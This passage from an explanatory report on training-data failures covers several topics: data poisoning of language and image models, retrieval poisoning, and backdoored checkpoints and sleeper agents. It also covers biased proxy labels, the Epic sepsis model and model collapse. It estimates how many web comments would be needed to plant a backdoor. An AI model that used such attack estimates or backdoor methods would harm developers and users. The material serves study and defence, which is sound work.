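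Nobody could have vandalised Wikipedia on that scale, because its administrators block accounts and limit the rate of editing. Wikipedia is also a small part of a modern training set. Graf and colleagues estimate that it makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3, so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.004% of the collection. That is far too little to make a model worse in general, though it could be enough for a narrow attack.

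The maintainers of six datasets have since published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from each file, so that users can discard any downloaded picture that doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues added this check as an option to the downloading program behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. The check also rejects pictures that have changed harmlessly. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had presumably just been resized or recompressed, but a user who requires a match loses them all. Three newer datasets came out without hashes even after the team had publicised the problem.

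Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness in the snapshots. The team proposed visiting articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. On English Wikipedia, editors catch about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

### Public comments

Most training text comes from ordinary websites that an attacker doesn't own and can't edit, but many of these sites let visitors post comments. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment on a random Common Crawl page would end up in a training set. They measured the probability of each step in between, using only pages that had passed the previous step, and multiplied the results.

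| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5%, so the overall success rate is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set, the number that was enough for a gibberish backdoor, would have to try about 250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages, which automated commenting software can manage.

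The 190,000 figure depends on assumptions about the attacker. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker with a list of pages that have comments would need only about 6,300 successful posts, since 250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300. However, in a separate, larger count by the same team, only 23% of pages with comments accepted posts from people without an account. If the attacker can use only those pages, and they pass the filters as often as the rest, the number of random pages needed rises to about 820,000.

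The target of 250 is also doubtful. The 250 documents in the original experiment averaged 1,680 tokens each, while the comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of pages it appears on, matching that experiment would take about 8,400 comments and more than six million attempts.

The team simulated every injection by replacing real comments in saved copies of web pages, then ran the copies through the public Olmo 3 filters. They tested posting only on websites they had set up themselves, so the estimate leaves out spam detection and human moderators. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser. For deduplication, the team checked only whether removing duplicate documents would catch the poison. The Olmo 3 pipeline also removes repeated passages, which should catch the same comment pasted onto thousands of pages, but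 not thousands of differently worded comments.

The filters evaluate the whole page, and the comment itself makes little difference. Real comments got through the three filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than poisoned ones. When the team had a language model repeatedly revise the poisoned comments to get past the filters, their survival rate did not significantly improve.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tried this on pages that had already passed the filters. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of the poisoned documents, the trigger of a backdoor for harmful requests in 6.7%, and a planted claim, such as that one company's products are better than another's, in 65.3%. Rewriting would thus have destroyed nearly all of the poison in the 250-document experiment, but most false statements in fluent English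 would have survived. Backdoors whose trigger looks like ordinary text might also survive more often than those triggered by a strange string of characters.

Advertisements failed as another route for poisoning, even though anybody can pay to place text on other people's websites. The team found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before the scripts that fetch the advertisements have run, so 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, most slots filled, but the usual format keeps an advertisement in a separate frame that text extraction does not read, and none of the text they recovered came from an advertiser.

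### Tay

The best-known real case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day. Users had got it to post racist and other abusive messages. Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group who had exploited a vulnerability.

The attack and the harm it caused are well established, but how much Tay had learned is less clear. Some of its worst messages came from users who told it to repeat their words, which requires no change to a model. Tay also picked up material from live conversations with almost no screening, whereas a modern language model learns from text collected and filtered over months. The case is good evidence that strangers will corrupt a system that learns directly from them, but it provides little evidence about pretraining.

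### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers but produced an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, which led some researchers to suspect that the articles were meant for AI systems.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a question worded as if the claim were true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of the 450 answers, and seven of the ten cited Pravda articles as sources.

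Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) replied in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*. They asked four chatbots their own questions and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, in most cases with a warning that the source was disputed. They think chatbots cite these sites mainly when a question is about a *data void*, a subject with few reliable pages, and that deliberate manipulation of the models is not needed to explain the citations.

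Much of the gap between 33% and 5% probably comes from how the questions were asked. Two of NewsGuard's three versions assumed the falsehood or asked for help with it. That is a fair test of how a chatbot behaves under pressure, but a poor estimate of what an ordinary user sees. The data-void explanation is persuasive because it fits how retrieval works. If a search for an obscure claim returns ten pages and eight come from one network, that network will dominate the answer, however small its share of the web. The network could still do harm, because anyone who publishes millions of articles will fill many voids, even unintentionally.

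Neither study shows that Pravda articles changed a model's parameters. A chatbot that links to an article has usually just looked it up, so the links are evidence of retrieval. Some of the network's text may well be in training sets too, but to measure its effect, researchers would need to test the models with web access switched off and, ideally, compare them with models trained without that text.

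### Nightshade, Poison Fountain and the Reddit group

Other people poison data openly, as a protest. Nightshade, a free tool from the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures in ways that people barely notice but that mislead image generators trained on them. An altered picture of a dog, for instance, might teach a generator to associate the word "dog" with features of cats. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found in *Nightshade* that fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a generator's response to a particular word. So few are enough because even a dataset of hundreds of millions of images may contain relatively few for any one word.

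The effect is well supported in the laboratory, and people downloaded the tool 250,000 times in the first five days after its release in January 2024. But there is no good public evidence that it has damaged a commercial image generator. People who downloaded it may not have posted altered pictures, and developers can filter images or go back to an older dataset.

Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, targets language models. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that website owners hide links in their pages that lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. Poison Fountain provides the links. One of its members told *The Register* that the people behind it work for major American AI companies. At the launch, Landymore wrote that it was unclear how many sites would join and whether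 AI companies could easily remove the material.

The campaign exists, but no one has established that it has affected any model. Its poison has no trigger and is meant to make models worse at programming in general, and that kind of damage depends on the poison rate. A few hundred bad files would be negligible next to the enormous amount of honest code on the web, much of which already has bugs. Developers also reward models during post-training for code that passes tests, which probably corrects some of what models learn from bad examples.

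A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI briefly got a false story into DuckDuckGo's AI summaries, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The group started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Its members coordinated to post a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7. People who asked DuckDuckGo whether the president was dead then got an AI summary saying he was, with the invented date and cause. The summary has since been corrected.

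DuckDuckGo's answer is much more likely to have come from retrieval than from training, although AdNews describes the model as having absorbed the story. The answer had appeared and disappeared within about ten weeks of the invented date, which leaves little time to collect the posts, train a model on them and release it. The posts were obvious jokes, and one gave the vice president's age at death as 205. Reddit took no action against the group because it considers the content clearly satirical, and a person reading the whole post would agree. The summary repeated the central claim without the details that showed it was a joke.

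Retrieval poisoning can be hard to tell from marketing. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that these groups do much the same thing as companies that write web pages to influence AI answers about their brands. A search company therefore can't identify falsehoods from signs of coordination alone.

### Tampered datasets and model checkpoints

An attacker can bypass the crawlers and filters by tampering with a dataset or model that developers download directly. Many companies build their products from a public fine-tuning dataset or a *checkpoint* (a saved copy of a model's parameters) posted by someone else. Hu and colleagues assumed that post-training data is usually private and safe, but that assumption fails when the data comes from a stranger.

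In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues explain how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make a coding agent run an attacker's code on the user's computer. The report comes from Microsoft's security researchers and the team that attacks the company's AI systems to find weaknesses. Microsoft presents it as research into what such files can do, which gives developers a reason to take precautions, but it should not be counted as a known attack on real users.

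*Kerkoporta* (2026) describes a test from the same month that used a similar route. The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to plant backdoors in them. They ran the compromised models inside three agent harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They also ran standard programming benchmarks before and after the poisoning to see whether a user would notice a difference.

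Ordinary security software offers limited help against a poisoned checkpoint because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, the model contains no malicious program to find.

A checkpoint can acquire a backdoor without any poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) shows that somebody with access to a model's parameters can create one by editing fewer than ten neurons. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft has not yet seen this technique in the wild.

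### Has poisoned pretraining caused wide harm?

No public case described here shows poisoned pretraining data causing false answers to real users. Tay's false answers came from live conversation, and those in the other cases most likely came from retrieval. The evidence on pretraining comes from experiments.

Carlini and colleagues made one of the few direct searches for a real attack. They searched two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In the smaller dataset they found one, whose new owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M they found none, but they could check only a few thousand of the more than four million domains where images had changed. At the time, they knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset.

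The lack of a documented case is some evidence that no planted belief has affected millions of answers, because that would be fairly easy to notice. It is much weaker evidence against backdoors, because even a victim who saw one at work might take it for an ordinary mistake, and very few outsiders can inspect a commercial model's training data.

Faster feedback also gives attackers a practical reason to prefer retrieval for now. An attacker who gets a false page into search results can check the same day whether it shows up in answers, and try again if it doesn't. A poisoned training document has to get through the crawler and the filters, its effect has to survive post-training, and the attacker may wait a year to learn whether it worked.

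### Protest and collateral damage

Campaigners give different reasons for poisoning. Nightshade's developers say they want to make training on unlicensed pictures expensive enough that companies will pay artists instead, not to break image generators. Poison Fountain, however, says on its website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens the human species. Landymore reports that its members think regulation can't be enough because the technology has already spread around the world.

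TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". Bad code would harm programmers who rely on a model and the customers who use their software, few of whom had any say in how the company gathered its data. In the DuckDuckGo case, people who had asked a reasonable question were misled.

A poisoning campaign against the largest AI companies could do more harm to a university's open model, or to speakers of a small language, than to the companies themselves. Graf and colleagues point out that models with open training data are easier to target because their developers publish the sources and filters that other companies keep secret. Languages with little text online are also more exposed, since a given amount of poison makes up a larger share of the available training data.

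Making a model so obviously bad that people give up on it takes a high poison rate. A poisoning campaign of realistic size is more likely to leave a model that fails on a few subjects but works well on almost everything else, and people would go on trusting it. This weakens the argument campaigners could make that some harm now is justified if it makes people stop relying on AI.

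## Training data that misrepresent the task

A model can fail particular people or subjects even if nobody tampered with its data. Its developers may have trained it on *labels* (the answers attached to training examples) that measure something other than what they care about. Some labels may be wrong, or the cases the model is used on may differ from those it was trained on. The effects of these faults on widely used systems are well documented, unlike those of poisoned pretraining. Collecting more data fixes some of these faults, but in other cases it only makes a wrong answer more certain.

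### A label that measures the wrong thing

Developers often have no record of the thing they want to predict, so they train models on a *proxy label*, a substitute that is easier to measure. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year.

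Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used of these tools using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical spending the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their predicted spending was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

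The software predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. This gap arose because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, so even a perfect prediction of spending would have ranked sick Black patients too low. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several likely causes of the lower spending, including poorer access to care, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors.

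To estimate the effect, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Real software probably couldn't achieve that, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year to be predicted. For a more realistic test, the team changed only the label. They trained three new models on the same inputs and looked at the 3% of patients whom each ranked highest.

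| Label | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. Doctors' judgement made much less difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, a gap that chance could easily explain.

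The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with spending cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to build the change into a later version of the software. These results come from existing records and don't show how many more people got help.

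More data of the same kind would not have solved the problem. A model trained to minimize squared error learns the average label of patients with similar records, so more data brings its predictions closer to average spending without reducing the difference between spending and need. Held-out testing can't reveal that difference either, because the held-out labels also measure spending.

### Labels that are mistakes

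Even when the label is well chosen, some examples are labeled incorrectly. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller looked for labeling mistakes in the test sets of ten popular image, text and audio datasets. Software flagged suspicious labels and people checked them. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Researchers use these labels to score models, so some correct answers were marked as errors.

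Whether more data helps depends on whether the mistakes lean in one direction. Suppose that 60% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and that a classifier predicts whichever label is more common among them. If clerks flip 20% of the labels at random, sick to healthy and healthy to sick alike, the share labelled as sick becomes

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

This is still a majority, so with enough records the classifier makes the right prediction. But if doctors miss 20% of the true cases and never wrongly diagnose a healthy patient, the share is only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the classifier predicts that these patients are healthy. It might still be right by chance with ten records, but with a million it is practically certain to be wrong.

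Random mistakes can still matter to individuals. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, asked how many predictions could change if a few training labels had been different. Their term *dataset multiplicity* refers to the many slightly different datasets that developers could plausibly have ended up with. For a linear model fitted by least squares, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels,

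prediction = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

where the weights z depend only on the inputs. In the earlier example of a line fitted to ten points, raising the value at x = 5 by 1 raises the prediction at x = 6 by 0.45, while the same change at x = 3 raises it by only 0.14. To find out how far a prediction could move if any k labels might be wrong, a program just changes the k labels with the greatest influence on it. It doesn't have to try every combination.

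The team applied this method to three classification tasks.

| Share of labels that may be wrong | Income above $50,000 | Mortgage approval | Handwritten 1 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.9% could change | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 49.3% | 38.7% | 15.6% |
| 2% | 76.7% | 66.3% | 39.2% |

These are worst cases, because the program picks the most damaging 1% of labels separately for each person. The table therefore doesn't show that a single corrected dataset would reverse half of the income predictions. Random mistakes would largely cancel out. But a bank that suspects that 1% of its labels are wrong can't assure a rejected applicant near the borderline that any reasonable version of the data would have led to the same decision.

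In four of the five states that Meyer and colleagues compared, income predictions were more stable for men than for women, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. Developers can make predictions more stable by penalising large parameters during training, though this reduces accuracy somewhat, or they can pass cases with unstable predictions to a person. The exact calculation works only for linear models, so it can't be used to measure how stable a neural network's predictions are.

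### Why reweighting fails for missing cases

Labels can be accurate and still come from the wrong mix of cases. Sort the cases into types, where a type includes both the input and the right answer. Let t be a type's share of the training data, u its share of the cases in use, and L the model's average loss on it. The expected loss in use is

R = Σ u L = Σ t w L, where w = u/t

The ratio w is the *importance weight*. A developer who knows it can correct for a distribution shift by counting each training example w times. If emergency patients make up 10% of a hospital's training records but 30% of the patients it will use the model on, each emergency patient's record should count three times.

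Weighting becomes unreliable when a type of case is rare in the training data. Suppose a type makes up one in 10,000 training examples but one in 100 cases in deployment. A developer with 100,000 training examples has ten of that type, each with a weight of 100. If a model that was not trained on those ten gets three wrong, its estimated error rate for the type is 30%, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Weighting does not reduce that uncertainty because it adds no new examples.

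For a type that is absent from the training data, t is zero and the weight u/t doesn't exist. The full formula then has two parts:

R = Σ(types in training) t w L + Σ(types absent from training) u L

A developer can use the training examples to estimate only the first sum, however the examples are weighted. If 1% of the cases in deployment are of types absent from the training data, a model that gets all of them wrong has an overall error rate only one percentage point higher than an otherwise identical model that gets them all right, and the developer cannot tell from the training data which of the two models they have.

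In the straight-line example, a sixth of the inputs during use lay between 5 and 6, where the training data had no points. A developer who had assumed a quadratic curve would have predicted those values perfectly, but only because the assumption happened to be true. Collecting more points between 0 and 5 would make the straight line's slope more certain but would leave its errors above 5 almost as large.

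More data from the same source can also reinforce a misleading clue. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (Creager, 2023) discusses features that predict well in training but are unreliable in use. In one of its experiments, the colour of a digit goes with one label in training and the opposite label in testing. Colour will look like a good clue no matter how many such training images a developer collects, unless the data also include images that break the pattern.

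### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use medical-records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

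Researchers usually judge such a model by its *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 50%. Epic reported 76–83%, but a team at the University of Michigan measured 63% when it tested the model on 38,455 of the university's hospital stays from 2018 and 2019.

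The team set the alert threshold at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%), even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, partly because most patients don't have the condition. It did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 stays it flagged.

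Part of the gap between 63% and Epic's figures comes from how Epic labelled sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics, so the model in effect learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so a high score could just reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later test in which the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients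 before treatment began.

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before switching the model on. It also pointed to the 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, as Epic says, but it would also miss more than 67% of cases, and the AUC of 63% doesn't depend on the threshold. Singh accepts that Epic's analysis was correct under the company's own definition of sepsis, but that doesn't establish whether the definition is useful to a hospital.

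The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests of the original model with AUCs from 47%, slightly worse than chance, to 83%. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. A single average from the developer's own data would have misled many hospitals.

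COVID-19 changed the mix of patients within each hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared sepsis alerts in the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and the team didn't measure whether the extra alerts were wrong. This is good evidence that the model's inputs shifted, but not that its accuracy fell.

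Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the new model trains on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. Its AUC was 82–92%, compared with 65–84% for the original model in the same systems. The team then set a threshold for each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

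| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 82% | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 85% | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 90% | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 92% | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new model is clearly better, and some of the improvement probably comes from fixing the label and training on local patients. But the same score still means different things at different hospitals. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Staff using the model to predict sepsis within the next 12 hours would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each real case.

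The last column of the table matters because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. The test therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, and the model gave them no usable warning. The clinical definition counts only patients who eventually received antibiotics and tests for infection, so untreated sepsis is still missing from the labels. Wong and colleagues didn't test whether the new model saves lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

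### Waymo and closed freeways

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars drive in ordinary traffic all day but only occasionally encounter a closed freeway. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that in April and May 2026 cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. At least 13 such incidents occurred, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). In June Waymo recalled nearly its entire US fleet to change the software.

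The problem had returned by November 11, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). The department says three cars drove into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, its second freeway pause of the year. California's restriction will stay until the company corrects the problems.

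Waymo filed two more recalls that month, one involving closed freeway lanes and the other involving intersections where a person directs traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (2026) adds that the company was still working on a fix for the closed-lane problem and knew of no collisions or injuries related to it.

According to published analyses by Waymo, which has an obvious interest in the comparison, its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. This doesn't conflict with the cars' failures at road closures, because an incursion that hurts nobody isn't counted as an injury crash, and even a serious weakness in a rare situation would barely change the average. If one mile in 100,000 involved a closed road, and the cars were 100 times as likely to crash there as elsewhere, their overall crash rate would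 rise by only about 0.1%. The low injury rate is a reason to prefer these cars in ordinary traffic, but it gives little reassurance to a road worker in a closed lane.

These reports don't establish that thin training data caused the failures. The cars might have detected the cones and signs correctly and then planned a bad route, or relied on a map that didn't show the closure. But the failures do fit what we would expect if closures are rare and varied, and the second recall for closed lanes suggests that the changes made in June didn't cover every kind of closure. Another hundred million miles of ordinary driving would make the estimate of the average crash rate more precise but would include few closures. Staged or simulated closures would provide many more examples, though only of the kinds that engineers think to include.

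## Training on the output of earlier models

Earlier models produced a growing share of the text and images that developers collect for training. Even when this data contains no deliberate falsehoods, it is slightly inaccurate, because every model reproduces its training data imperfectly. These errors can build up when each new model learns from the previous one's output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) calls this process *model collapse*. In the early stage, a model loses information about rare cases in the tails of the original data. In the late stage, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

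### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace model collapse to three kinds of error. Their names for these errors differ from the standard terms but are easy to confuse with them.

| Their term | Meaning | Closest standard term |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical approximation error | A finite sample leaves some information out | Estimation error |
| Functional expressivity error | The model is not flexible enough to match the data, as when a developer fits one bell curve to data with two peaks | Approximation error |
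| Functional approximation error | The training method has limits that would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model | Optimisation error |

The last match is loose because the paper's category also covers a poor choice of training objective, which the standard decomposition takes as given. Statistical error is the main cause, since every generation draws a new finite sample. Limited flexibility by itself adds error only once. For example, a single bell curve fits data with two peaks badly, but a second bell curve fitted to the first one's output can match it exactly.

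### How rare cases disappear

Suppose that an event has a probability of 0.1% and a developer draws 1,000 examples. The chance that none of them contains the event is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a rare event is missing from the first sample, a model that simply reproduces the sample's frequencies gives the event a probability of zero. Neither that model nor any later model trained only on its output can produce the event. If the event does appear in the first sample, it faces a similar risk in the next. For an event expected to appear once in the first sample, the chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two samples and 84% after ten. If the process continues long enough, the models produce only one outcome.

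Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the time it takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original data. A word that occurred 100 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 rounds of training.

Real language models can lose rare outputs more slowly or more quickly than this example suggests. A neural network can give some probability to a sentence that was not in its training data, which slows the loss. But *A Tale of Tails* (2024) points out that common settings for generating text exclude unlikely words or reduce their probability, so rare outputs can disappear faster than sampling alone would explain.

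### Why the variance shrinks

A similar loss happens with continuous data. Draw n numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve), estimate its mean and variance, draw n new numbers from the fitted curve, and repeat. The usual variance estimate is unbiased, so on average each curve is as wide as the one before. In symbols,

new variance = old variance × X/(n − 1)

where X is a random number, from the chi-squared distribution, that averages n − 1. The multiplier therefore averages 1, yet repeated multiplication still drives the variance towards zero. To see why, imagine a multiplier that is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. One of each leaves 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the original variance.

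When each round uses n numbers and n is large, the typical variance after k rounds is about e^(−k/n) of the original. With 100 numbers per round, it falls to about 37% of the original after 100 rounds, while with a million, the same drop would take a million rounds.

Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero and that the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this distance grows because the mean drifts a little in every round, not because the tails are lost. In any single run, the drift dies out as the variance shrinks, but the expected distance keeps growing because of a few rare runs in which the variance becomes enormous.

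### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the 64 tokens after each block, and used the results as a training dataset of the same size for the next generation of the model. They ran each experiment five times and measured perplexity on real wikitext2 articles.

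Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations kept none of the real text, performance fell. The paper gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. Schaeffer and colleagues read the plotted results in an earlier version as showing perplexity levelling off at 12.5–50% above the first model's, which better fits a rise from 20 to 28. On either reading, the later models were much better than the untuned one. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original data, performance degraded only slightly.

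The averages do not show how strange some of the output was. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations wrote more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Penalising repeated phrases doubled the perplexity, so repetition was not the whole explanation.

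The experiment is good evidence that errors can build up within a few generations, but it was a harsh test. It used beam search to generate text, which looks for highly probable continuations and so would have favoured common phrasing even without sampling error. The model was also tiny by current standards.

### Replacing data or adding to it

In the harsher version of that experiment, each generation's text replaced the previous training data. On the web, new pages are mostly added to the old ones, and archives keep copies of both. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the data with adding to it. The team trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size, and the team trained the next model from scratch,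 either on the new collection alone or on the new collection and all the earlier data.

The loss on test stories rose from round to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the team added them to the old ones. Adding stories also makes the dataset bigger, so the team ran a control in which the dataset grew just as fast but contained none of the original stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly, which shows that keeping the original stories mattered. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those originals, so the experiment tested the effect of losing the original data rather than human writing.

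The team also proved a bound for linear models. Let d be the number of inputs, T the number of examples added per round and σ² the variance of the random noise in the labels. After n rounds, the expected squared error beyond that noise is

replacing: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

adding: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. It stays small because the data from round i make up only 1/i of the training set when they arrive, so their noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

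| Rounds | Replacing | Replacing, with a growing dataset (approximate) | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

This is a strong reply to the prediction that models will inevitably become useless, because the error stays bounded as long as developers keep the original data, even if they add no new real data. A bounded error can still mean some loss of quality. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with a face-image generator, the error still rose slowly even though they kept the old images, and the generated faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds that keeping old data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

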